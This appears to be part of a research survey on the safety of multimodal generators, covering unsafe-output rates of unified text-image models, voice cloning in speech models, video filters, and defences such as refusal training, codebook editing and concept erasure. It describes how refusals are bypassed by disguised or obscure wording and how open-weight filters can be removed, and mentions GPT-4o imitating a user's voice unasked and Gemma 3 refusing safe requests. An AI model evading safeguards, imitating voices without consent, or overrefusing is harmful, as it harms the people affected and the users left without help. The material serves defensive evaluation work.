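The team's main judge was Qwen3-VL-8B. They also had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge some of the outputs to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the main judge. The table gives contextual unsafe rates. For the four models that both judges scored, the rates leave out a few requests that the larger judge's provider blocked.

| Model | Text, small judge | Images, small judge | Text, large judge | Images, large judge |
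|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 81.3% | 15.1% | – | – |
| Emu3 | 80.8% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Bagel | 46.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| Janus Pro | 33.8% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| Tar-7B | 25.7% | 20.4% | 21.0% | 45.5% |
| Harmon | 18.9% | 15.6% | – | – |
| Tar-1.5B | 11.6% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Show-o2 | 9.7% | 20.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.8% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 43.2% |

According to the small judge, six of the eight open models were less safe in text than in images. With the large judge, the rates of unsafe images roughly doubled, while the rates of unsafe text changed by only a few points. Janus Pro and Tar-7B were then less safe in images than in text, which is consistent with text refusals failing to carry over to images.

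The small judge's lower image rates are probably closer to human opinion. People agreed with the small judge on 92.3% of text-to-image outputs, while the two judges agreed with each other on only 71% to 75%. If those figures hold for the same pictures, the large judge could match people on at most about 83%. Peng and colleagues, however, infer that their main results may slightly underestimate the risk.

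Gemini shows the gap most clearly, because in this test one model produced both the text and the images. It almost never wrote harmful text but drew unsafe images in 19.1% of cases, about as often as the open models. Under the small judge, image rates vary little across models, whereas text rates range from under 1% to over 80%. Whether a model appears safer in text therefore depends mainly on how well it refuses text requests. JanusFlow and Emu3 explicitly refused only about 1% to 2% of the harmful text requests, so they had few refusals to lose when the same harm was requested as an image.

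The wording of the text requests explains another part of the conflict with UniSAFE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct produced unsafe text in 1.0% of cases in Uni-SafeBench and 48.7% in UniSAFE. Many of Peng and colleagues' text requests in Uni-SafeBench are openly malicious, and assistants learn to refuse such requests. For UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues had Gemini disguise the requests as ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising something. A model that refuses only blunt requests offers little protection, in text or images, against someone who words a request carefully.

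### Unified models against specialised ones

Peng and colleagues also ask whether turning a language model into a unified model weakens its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced harmful text for 1.9% of malicious requests. The rate was higher for three unified models built from it, at 9.7% for Show-o2, 25.7% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for Bagel. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a rate of 3.2%, compared with 11.6% for Tar-1.5B and 18.9% for Harmon, which were built from it. Because these tasks only involve text, poor image generation can't explain the difference.

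The evidence from the DeepSeek models is less convincing. Janus Pro's text rate was 34.0%, compared with 2.1% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, and Peng and colleagues again attribute the increase to unification. But Janus Pro started from a base model without safety training. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a closer comparison because it comes from the same base model and also lacks safety training. Its rate was 34.1%, so the missing safety training accounts for the whole difference in this family.

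The team measured first-token probabilities in replies to 630 harmful text requests to see what had changed inside the Qwen-based models. Tokens associated with a refusal had a combined probability of 0.942 in the original Qwen2.5-7B, 0.173 in Tar-7B and about 0.00002 in Bagel. This measure is loose, because the judge labelled only 27.3% of Qwen's replies as explicit refusals. Either some of these tokens also begin other safe replies, or the judge must have missed many refusals. Still, the large drop shows that retraining changed how the models begin to answer, even when no image is involved.

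These results don't show that learning to draw causes the loss. Unification also changes the training data and nearly all of the weights, and any further training can erode refusals if the data contain no examples of them. A fair test would train a second copy of Qwen on the same amount of extra text and picture comprehension, without any drawing. Peng and colleagues accept this limit and attribute the loss to current methods as a whole. They note that the developers of these open models generally added no safety training after unification, which would be the obvious remedy to try.

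They also claim that open unified models are less safe than models specialised for generation. Their experiment can't support this for images, because none of the 16 models is a dedicated image generator. They compared unified models with specialised ones only on text and on questions about pictures.

Finally, they counted zero refusals, which fits their view that open image pipelines are structurally hard to combine with refusal. But the scoring contributes to that count, because the judge's instructions for images allow only "safe" and "unsafe", and a refusal would count as safe. Still, Lee and colleagues independently found no refusals or error messages from the open models, so the count of zero is probably right.

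Gemini can refuse requests, but its unsafe rate for malicious edits was still 45.4% in the same sample as the table above. That was more than twice its rate for text-to-image requests and not far below Bagel's 50.2%.

### GPT-4o's attitudes in comics and in text

In 2025, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum whose members have a strong interest in AI safety, compared the attitudes GPT-4o expressed about itself in writing and in pictures, often comics. For example, they looked at its attitude towards having its goals changed. The pictures tended to express stronger opinions and feelings than the written answers.

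One interpretation is that OpenAI's training on human feedback made GPT-4o restrained in text but hardly affected its images, so the images show what the model would write without that training. That would be the same failure the safety tests look for, where restraint in text doesn't carry over to images. OpenAI describes image generation as built into GPT-4o, which can use the text and pictures in a conversation when it generates an image. If that description is accurate, the experiments compare one model in two media rather than two separate models.

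This interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Comics are full of conflict and surprise, so a model that has learned to draw them may add drama to any subject. GPT-4o may also take on a different character when it draws, one that is no closer to what it "really" believes. Written scripts for the same comics would be a useful control. If the scripts were as emotional as the drawings, the genre would explain the emotion better than the medium.

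Both explanations need testing on other models, preferably ones with open weights, so that researchers can compare a model's internal states when it answers the same question in words and in a picture. If the states were nearly the same until the last layers, the difference in attitude would probably arise late, as the model turned its answer into words or an image. If they diverged early, the model would be treating the two requests as different tasks from the start.

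## Speech, sound and video

When a model learns to refuse requests in text, the refusals often don't carry over to the images it generates. They should carry over to speech more easily, because a spoken reply consists of words. In Alibaba's Qwen Omni models, the backbone generates the reply as text and a speech module then converts it to audio, so a refusal in the text is also spoken. But the audio can still cause harm by imitating a real person's voice, whatever the words are.

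### Codec tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. The Qwen Omni models convert incoming sound to 16,000 numbers a second, so a ten-second sentence has 160,000, far too many for a language model to predict one by one. An audio codec shortens the list. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound, called a frame, into a vector, and the codec replaces the vector with entries from a codebook, much as Janus Pro does with patches of a picture. The index numbers of those entries are the codec tokens, and a decoder turns them back into sound. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a frame of generated speech lasts 80 milliseconds, so ten seconds take 125 frames.

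One codebook is too coarse for a voice, so the model uses several in a row, a method called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook approximates the frame's vector $z$, the second approximates the error that the first left, and so on:

$$c_k = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_k} \lVert r_{k-1} - c \rVert_2, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - c_k, \qquad r_0 = z$$

The decoder uses the sum of the chosen codebook entries. Suppose $z$ is the single number 0.77, the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The entry nearest to $z$ in the first codebook is 1, which leaves an error of −0.23. The entry nearest to that error in the second codebook is −0.2, so the sum is 0.8 and the remaining error is only −0.03. The Qwen Team credits this extra capacity with reproducing diverse voices faithfully.

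*Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) connects the model's speech tokens to an existing codec, Mimi, and cites public code for fine-tuning the speech module. Qwen3-Omni's weights are also open, so a developer could probably train it on recordings of a new speaker. Limiting users to a short menu of approved voices is therefore the service's choice, and someone running the model privately can remove that limit.

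### A spoken reply, step by step

Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model, which Alibaba offers as an online service. The team calls the model's backbone the Thinker and its speech module the Talker.

The program first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder compresses every 16 columns into one vector, so the Thinker receives 6.25 vectors for each second of speech. The vectors arrive in chunks, so the Thinker can start processing the question early. The Thinker then generates its answer as text, one token at a time.

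The Talker is a second language model that outputs codec tokens. It receives the answer as the Thinker generates it, the earlier text of the conversation, and the Thinker's internal representations of any sound and pictures, which help it choose a suitable tone. Its own system prompt specifies the voice. For each frame, the Talker predicts the first codec token, a small module predicts the rest, and a convolutional network turns the tokens into sound. That network needs only the current and earlier frames, so playback can begin almost immediately.

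Text and speech run at different rates, and in Qwen3-Omni, which handled them on two parallel tracks, the mismatch could lead to skipped words and wrong pronunciations. Qwen3.5-Omni puts both kinds of token in one sequence and applies a rule at every point in it:

$$\frac{n_{\text{speech}}}{n_{\text{text}}} \le \frac{N_{\text{speech}}}{N_{\text{text}}}$$

The small letters count the tokens so far, and the capitals count those in the whole reply. The speech can't get ahead of the text, so if a reply has 12 text tokens and 60 speech frames, the Talker can have produced at most 20 frames, or 1.6 seconds of sound, when the fourth text token appears.

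This matters for safety because the script is readable, which is also the main advantage of a written prompt. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the first model with this design, the Talker also received the Thinker's hidden states for the reply text. The Qwen Team removed them in Qwen3-Omni, arguing that text tokens hold effectively the same information. The team notes that a safety filter can now intervene on the text before the Talker speaks it.

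Sound and pictures still pass from one model to the other as vectors. The team does this partly so that a spoken translation can preserve the timbre of the original speaker's voice. A text filter can't inspect these vectors, and they could plausibly carry a user's voice into the output without anyone asking for it.

Refusals may also carry over from typed to spoken requests. The Thinker initially answered spoken questions less well than typed ones, so the Qwen Team trained it to answer spoken questions the same way it had answered the typed versions. The training was meant to improve fluency and reasoning, but if the typed answer was a refusal, it would also teach the model to refuse the spoken request.

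The team trains the Talker in four stages, first on more than 20 million hours of speech, then on a cleaner selection, then with human preferences and automatic rewards, and finally on recordings of particular speakers. The team describes these stages as ways to make speech natural, stable and true to the target voice, but none of them addresses which voices the Talker shouldn't imitate.

### Sound from a diffusion model

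For sounds such as rain, traffic or music, a system can use diffusion instead, as NExT-GPT does with AudioLDM. A spectrogram is a grid, so a latent diffusion model can generate it in the same way as a picture. A separate network, the vocoder, then converts the spectrogram into a waveform. Like Stable Diffusion, this kind of generator can't refuse a request.

Diffusion also works for speech, but it is slow to start. Qwen2.5-Omni turned codec tokens into sound with a diffusion model, which needed a block of tokens before it could start. Qwen3-Omni instead uses a convolutional network that can start after one frame.

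Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches in NExT-OMNI, which uses codebook tokens for sound but corrects them in parallel. The model processes long recordings in pieces of up to 15 seconds. The researchers report that it responds 1.2 times as fast as models that predict one token after another. Because all the sound in a piece is ready at about the same time, a monitor could check the whole piece before the user hears any of it, but the user would wait longer for the first word.

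### Conditioning a video generator

A diffusion video generator works much like an image generator, but its latent has an extra dimension for time. It removes noise from the frames of a short clip together, and layers that compare positions across frames keep a bird recognisable as it moves. The conditioning has to describe an event, including where things happen and in what order.

The companies with the best-known products publish little about how the language model connects to the generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer with native support for text, vision, video and audio inputs, but gives no further detail about its architecture. Liu and colleagues document the older JavisGPT (2025) well enough to trace a request through it, and its learned queries remain an option for newer video generators.

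Suppose a user uploads a clip of a crane wading and asks for a new one in which it takes off, with the sound of its wings. One encoder processes the frames and another processes the soundtrack. The program divides the sound features into one piece per frame, and a cross-attention layer merges each piece into the patches of its frame. Each resulting token represents how one part of the picture looks and sounds at one moment, so the backbone can connect a splash with the bird's foot.

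The backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, takes these tokens and the request as input. When it emits its start token, the program inserts two sets of learned queries. A small network turns the hidden states of the first set into a description of the event, in the format of the generator's own text encoder, T5-XXL. Another turns those of the second set into a description of place and time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first description is that a car starts its engine and leaves the screen. The second could add that the car is at the top left, the sound starts at two seconds, the car exits at seven and the sound fades at nine.

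The generator then removes noise from picture and sound jointly. Training reduces three errors at once:

$$L = \lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert_2 + \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_2 + \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(a_t, v_t, \hat{c}, \hat{s}, t) \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the projected descriptions of the event and of its place and time, $c$ and $s$ are the targets from the generator's own encoders, and $a_t$ and $v_t$ are the noisy sound and video. The last term is the usual denoising error. As in GILL, no term in the loss depends on whether the clip should be made. The description of place and time also lets the backbone control details that a caption would leave unspecified. If a request depends on who strikes first or when a gunshot is heard, a system like this should produce the intended scene more reliably than a generator given only a caption.

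### A voice identifies a person

A generated face or voice can harm a particular person when it imitates theirs, and a model that takes speech as input receives a sample of a real voice in every conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI didn't intend this, and the user apparently hadn't asked for it. GPT-4o processes text, sound and images in one network, so the user's speech is part of the sequence that the model continues. The model may have continued in the user's voice instead of its own, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

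OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had made with voice actors. It trained the model on example answers in these voices, and a separate classifier cut off the output during generation if the speaker didn't match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in English and in other languages (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

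Perfect recall is weaker evidence without the number of samples, which OpenAI doesn't give beside these figures. If a classifier misses none of $n$ samples, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000.

The precision is also hard to apply to ordinary use, because it depends on how many of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. Suppose half of them did. A precision of 0.96 would then mean false alarms in about 4% of the normal ones. If the model used a wrong voice in one real conversation out of 1,000, then 100,000 conversations would produce 100 correct alarms and more than 4,000 false ones. The actual test mix may have been quite different, so this example doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT ended conversations by mistake. OpenAI did warn that the safeguard ended more conversations than necessary when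 the language wasn't English.

Later products differ in what they permit. Qwen3.5-Omni lets users clone a voice by supplying a sample, whose codec tokens go into the Talker's system prompt. A classifier that detects voices outside an approved list doesn't help here, because the feature is meant to produce such voices. The service would need to know whether the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

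OpenAI took that route with its video app, Sora. *Launching Sora responsibly* describes "characters" that contain a person's appearance and voice. The person decides who may use the character, can withdraw permission, and can see every video that uses it, including drafts. Google was more cautious with Gemini Omni Flash, which can change what people say in an existing video. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was withholding that ability while it studied how to offer it safely.

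OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers its current voice models, reports that early testers found the models "policy-compliant by default" in areas such as voice cloning and impersonation, before the later rounds of safety work. It gives no rate to compare with the 2024 figures.

### Checking speech while someone listens

An image service can keep the user waiting a few more seconds while it inspects a finished picture, but a conversation doesn't allow for that pause. The Qwen Team breaks down the theoretical delay before Qwen3-Omni's first sound, with one user and spoken input, as follows.

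| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Processing the end of the question | 72 ms |
| First text token from the Thinker | 88 ms |
| First codec token from the Talker | 57 ms |
| Remaining codec tokens of the frame | 14 ms |
| Turning the frame into sound | 3 ms |
| Total | 234 ms |

A monitor that takes half a second would triple the delay. There is more time for checks once the reply is under way, because the model generates speech faster than the listener hears it. The smaller version of Qwen3.5-Omni, Flash, takes about 14 milliseconds to generate an 80-millisecond frame, so a three-second sentence takes a little over half a second. Its Thinker writes 177 tokens a second, so the text of a 40-token reply is complete in under a quarter of a second. By these figures, a service could check the text of a short reply, and even the sound of its first sentence, with a delay roughly as long as a slow human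 answer. The wait would be longer with many users at once or a long reply.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o suggest that refusals carry over from text to speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into audio with a speech generator, played them to the model, and applied its usual text classifier to a transcript of the reply. The model avoided unsafe content in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests. It avoided unnecessary refusals in 81% of the text tests and 82% of the audio tests. The drop in safety is much smaller than GPT-5's fourfold increase in unsafe output from text to images in UniSAFE, although the prompts and judges were different.

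The method can detect only harm that appears in the transcript. A sentence can read as harmless but sound threatening or sexual, and OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it might be more evocative than the same words in text. Synthetic prompts also lack much of what real calls contain, such as background noise and other people talking. OpenAI lists both limitations as possible gaps in the test.

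GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 as ChatGPT's default voice model, makes safety checks harder still to time. It listens and speaks continuously, so a turn has no fixed end at which to run a check. According to OpenAI, safeguards examine the input and output as the conversation unfolds, and can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. An interruption limits the harm, but the listener may already have heard the start of an unsafe sentence.

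OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with the model behind its previous product, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). One set of prompts came from recordings users had agreed to share, and OpenAI generated the other from its policies. Higher scores are better.

| Category | AVM, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
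| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because OpenAI built the tests around requests that its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each failed on a tenth of all requests, and their failures were unrelated, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second about 0.9. OpenAI's selection was clearly less extreme, but it favours the new model in the same way. The only visible decline, on emotional reliance with real prompts, occurred despite this advantage, though OpenAI says it isn't statistically significant.

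GPT-Live can pass complex work to OpenAI's other models, and the tests included this delegation, so a good score may partly reflect those models' safety training.

### Harm across a whole clip

A monitor has to connect a video's frames with one another and with the sound to notice some kinds of unsafe output. If someone reverses the order of the blows in a video of two men fighting, the victim becomes the attacker, yet every frame could appear in either version. A soundtrack can have a similar effect, for instance by adding an invented threat to footage of a politician standing at a lectern.

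Checking frames one at a time has another cost. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a page for developers, lists clips of up to ten seconds at 24 frames a second, which is 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the chance of blocking a harmless clip would be

$$1 - 0.999^{240} \approx 0.21$$

Neighbouring frames look alike, so in practice errors cluster and the true figure would be lower. Even so, a developer has to set a higher threshold for flagging each frame of a video than for flagging a single picture, which lets more harmful frames through.

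OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes more elaborate checks on a model that generates video with sound. Classifiers first check the prompt. After generation, other checks scan the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies can block the result. A scene description could record who struck first if the model that writes it captures the order of events.

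OpenAI tested the checks on finished videos by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2. It measured the share of unsafe videos the checks blocked and the share of harmless videos they let through. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the share of unsafe videos missed and the share of harmless videos wrongly blocked.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
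|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |

The checks missed about one violent video in 20 and blocked about one harmless video in 19 in the self-harm category. Fewer unsafe videos should reach this stage in the real product, where the prompt checks come first, but the number can't be estimated because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the test videos were unsafe. It does report this for its image product. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card also separates the harmful images that the prompt check caught from those that only the prompt check caught, which shows what each layer contributes. The Sora 2 figures combine frames, descriptions and transcripts,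 and can't show whether the system catches harm that depends on the order of events.

The table has no row for fraud or false footage of real events, although OpenAI names deception as an important concern. At launch in September 2025, OpenAI didn't offer video-to-video editing and blocked videos of real people who hadn't consented. It acknowledged that classifiers struggle with deceptive content that depends on context, and relied on marks showing a video's origin to address some of the remaining deceptive content.

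*OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, a report by the campaign group Ekō, describes how researchers used teenage accounts on the live service to generate videos of school shootings, drug abuse, self-harm and racist caricatures. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a filter that blocks 95% of violent videos will let some through to anyone who keeps trying. We can't work out the filter's failure rate from a handful of successes.

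Google has published less information that outsiders could check. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that testing found policy violations and potential for abuse, and that the company addressed specific issues before launch. The *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* reports no loss of safety compared with Veo 3.1. The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash lists automated and human testing, production filters and a watermark, but gives no safety results. In August 2026 the stable version of that model for developers was 1.1, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index includes a card for version 1.2, updated on 5 November.

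### How the evidence compares with that for images

OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy and ran the graders behind the safety figures for GPT-4o's voice mode, GPT-Live and Sora 2. The perfect recall for wrong voices, the near-equal safety of text and speech, and the improvement from AVM to GPT-Live are therefore known only from OpenAI's own testing. Google's statement about Veo 3.1 Lite is also a developer's account of its own product, and it includes no number.

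In image research, Lee et al. and Peng et al. provide a check on such claims because each tested many developers' models on the same requests. Their tests cover text and images but not speech or video, so the results can't confirm that refusals carry over to speech.

Qwen3-Omni would suit an independent test because its weights are open and the Thinker's text is available separately from the Talker's sound. Researchers could type and speak the same harmful requests, then have people judge both the recordings and the transcripts of the replies. If the two sets of judgments differed, the harm would be in the delivery. A speaker-recognition model could also measure how often the reply drifts towards the user's voice.

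## Experiments on safeguards in the backbone, the generator and the filters

The open unified models that Lee et al. and Peng et al. tested never explicitly refused to draw anything. To prevent unsafe output, a developer can train the backbone to decline, alter the generator, or put filters around both. In published tests, each approach stops much of the unsafe output, but all three have limits. A backbone's refusal works only if the program waits for its answer before generating. Changes to the generator often leave some harmful content or spoil some harmless pictures, and people who run an open model themselves can leave the filters out.

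### Teaching a backbone to refuse

The backbone is a good place for a safeguard because it interprets the whole request, including earlier messages and uploaded photographs. It can also explain a refusal or suggest an alternative, and refusing early avoids the computation of generating a picture.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, trained Janus Pro to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. First they taught the model an obscure expression for feet, which the refusal training would not cover. Then they trained it on requests for feet followed by refusals, and on other requests followed by agreement. Only the backbone's weights changed.

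On average over three training runs, the model refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet but only 24% of requests that used the obscure expression. It fulfilled every request for something else. Refusal rates varied a lot between runs but were always lower for the obscure expression.

The refusals also depended on the program around the model. In Janus Pro's standard drawing mode, which does not allow a text answer, the trained models still drew recognisable feet. This confirms part of the argument from design, that refusal training in text can leave the ability to draw intact.

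Other experiments in the same paper suggest why. When ChatGPT-5 reproduced and described nine well-known film posters, its pictures failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, while its descriptions failed 45%. The researchers also trained Janus Pro and a smaller model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented people by name. Both drew the right hair, eyes and accessories but did little better than guessing when asked to describe the same people. If a model can draw things it can't describe, refusal training based on words may miss some of what it can draw.

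The perfect score on harmless requests is encouraging, but the example the researchers give, a photo of a bench, is easy to tell apart from a picture of feet. Requests closer to the forbidden subject, such as an advertisement for sandals, would be a harder test. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a severe failure of refusal training in Gemma 3, a model that can answer questions about pictures. One training method raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 72 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of safe requests by about 71, so the model learned to refuse more often without learning which requests to refuse.

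### Redirecting a request

A backbone can also steer a request towards something acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training based on whether the answer is safe, instead of whether the request should be accepted or refused. In controlled experiments, this safe-completion training produced safer answers than refusal training when a request had both harmless and harmful uses. The two methods were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, and the safe answers were more helpful with safe-completion training.

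Those experiments cover text only. An image system could do something similar by drawing a battlefield from a distance when a user asks for a gory close-up. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) offers some evidence that this can happen without special training. When unified models planned a picture in words before drawing it, they produced less unsafe output, partly because the plans tended to be more neutral than the requests. The paper also found that this protection was fragile. Another drawback of redirection is that the user gets no explanation of what the system changed unless the backbone adds one.

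### Editing the image tokens of a unified model

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) presents a safeguard for models that generate images from codebook tokens. The safeguard changes the codebook so that the tokens are less able to represent harmful content, rather than training the backbone to refuse.

The method needs no human labels. The unified model draws pictures from a set of prompts, judges which pictures are harmful, and rewrites the prompts behind those, replacing the unsafe words. For each pair of prompts, the program collects the codebook vectors the model used and subtracts the safe set from the harmful one. It averages the differences and finds their main directions, $V_k$, which should represent the harmful content. Then it removes those directions from the codebook $W$:

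$$W' = W(I - \lambda P), \qquad P = V_k V_k^T$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much to remove. For example, with two-number vectors, a harmful direction of $(0,\ 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the entries $(0.7,\ 0.4)$ and $(0.7,\ 0.1)$ would both become $(0.7,\ 0)$, so a harmless picture that relied on the difference between them would lose it. To repair such damage, the researchers fine-tuned the codebook on safe pictures, changing it only in directions that the harmful content didn't use.

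They tested the result on I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that users posted on the picture gallery Lexica. The table gives the share of pictures that automated classifiers flagged before and after the change.

| Model | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro 1B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 21% | 40% → 23% | 53% → 32% |
| Janus Pro 7B | 9% → 5% | 32% → 18% | 36% → 19% | 47% → 28% |
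| VILA-U | 11% → 3% | 34% → 16% | 41% → 20% | 51% → 31% |
| Emu3 | 13% → 5% | 38% → 22% | 38% → 22% | 49% → 30% |

After fine-tuning, images generated from harmless prompts matched those prompts almost as well as before the researchers removed the harmful directions. The removal lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.752 on TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions about a picture to check whether it contains what the prompt described. Fine-tuning raised the score back to 0.789.

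The method roughly halved most kinds of harmful output. Repeating the procedure stopped helping after about three rounds, with violent content still at about 20%. One reason may be that the model finds its own training examples, so it can only remove what it recognises as harmful. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping harmful pictures out of the training data, which builds the protection into the weights from the start. But when Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image labelled unsafe, their generator still produced unsafe output for 16.6% of harmful prompts. A generator can probably combine harmless things it has learned, such as a knife, a person and a red liquid, into a harmful scene.

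Aerni and colleagues point out that a filter that searches captions for forbidden words keeps any explicit picture in the training data whose caption doesn't mention what it shows. If a developer discovers a gap after training, closing it by filtering requires retraining the model, so many researchers look for methods that work on a finished generator.

### Steering away from a concept during denoising

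Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the generator's weights alone and changes how the program uses its noise estimates. It builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the generator estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

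$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

The guidance scale $\omega$ is usually greater than 1. SLD adds a third estimate for a fixed text $c_{\text{risk}}$ that names unwanted content, such as hate and violence. In simplified form, it subtracts a correction $\gamma$ inside the brackets:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \omega\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \gamma\right]$$

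$$\gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{risk}}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

The weight $\mu$ is zero where the picture isn't moving towards the unwanted content, so most harmless pictures should change little.

Suppose a noise estimate has only two numbers, one that adds soldiers to the picture and one that adds blood. The empty prompt gives $(0,\ 0)$, a battlefield prompt gives $(1,\ 0.6)$, and the risk text gives $(0,\ 1)$. With $\omega = 2$, ordinary guidance returns $(2,\ 1.2)$. If $\mu = 0.5$, SLD returns $(2,\ 0.2)$, which keeps the soldiers and removes most of the blood.

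SLD's developers also created I2P, a set of real users' prompts for measuring how often a generator produces inappropriate pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Risks and Governance of Content Generated by Visual Generation*, consider it a good reflection of real threats because the prompts come from real users. But many of the prompts don't clearly ask for anything harmful. When Zhang and colleagues compared prompt sets for T2I-RiskyPrompt, only 32.0% of the images from I2P were risky, against 74.1% from their own prompts. I2P is therefore better suited to testing whether a safeguard prevents accidental harm than whether it stops someone determined to produce harmful images.

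Steering requires no training, and a developer can add it to an existing model as soon as a problem appears. But it slows generation because the generator needs an extra estimate at each step. Liu and colleagues also describe it as treating the symptom, since the generator still contains the unwanted concept.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses the same kind of difference between noise estimates to retrain the generator. The original generator $\epsilon_\theta$ supplies the target, and training adjusts a copy, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$, to match it when the prompt names the unwanted concept:

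$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_{\text{risk}}, t) \rightarrow \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{risk}}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ sets how strongly the copy should avoid the concept. In the battlefield example with $\eta = 1$, the target for the risk text is $(0,\ -1)$, so a prompt for blood now pushes the picture away from blood. The change is in the weights, so people who download the model also get the safeguard.

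Other methods calculate new weights directly, without step-by-step training. They usually alter the cross-attention layers, so that the words for an unwanted concept retrieve something neutral. According to Liu and colleagues, these edits often take only seconds but work less well when a harmful concept overlaps with a harmless one. In their example, nudity overlaps with human skin, so an edit may be too weak to remove the nudity or so strong that it damages ordinary portraits.

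Removed concepts can also return when a prompt expresses them indirectly. Developers have responded with adversarial training, searching for prompts that still produce the concept and training on those too. Liu and colleagues list several such methods, including AdvUnlearn and RECE.

### Nine defences on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested nine ways of changing or steering the generator on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced the intended risky content. It also shows two measures of damage to ordinary pictures. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

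| Defence | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – | 30.97 |
| *Steering* | | | | | | |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| *Direct editing* | | | | | | |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
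| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 23.05 | 28.35 |
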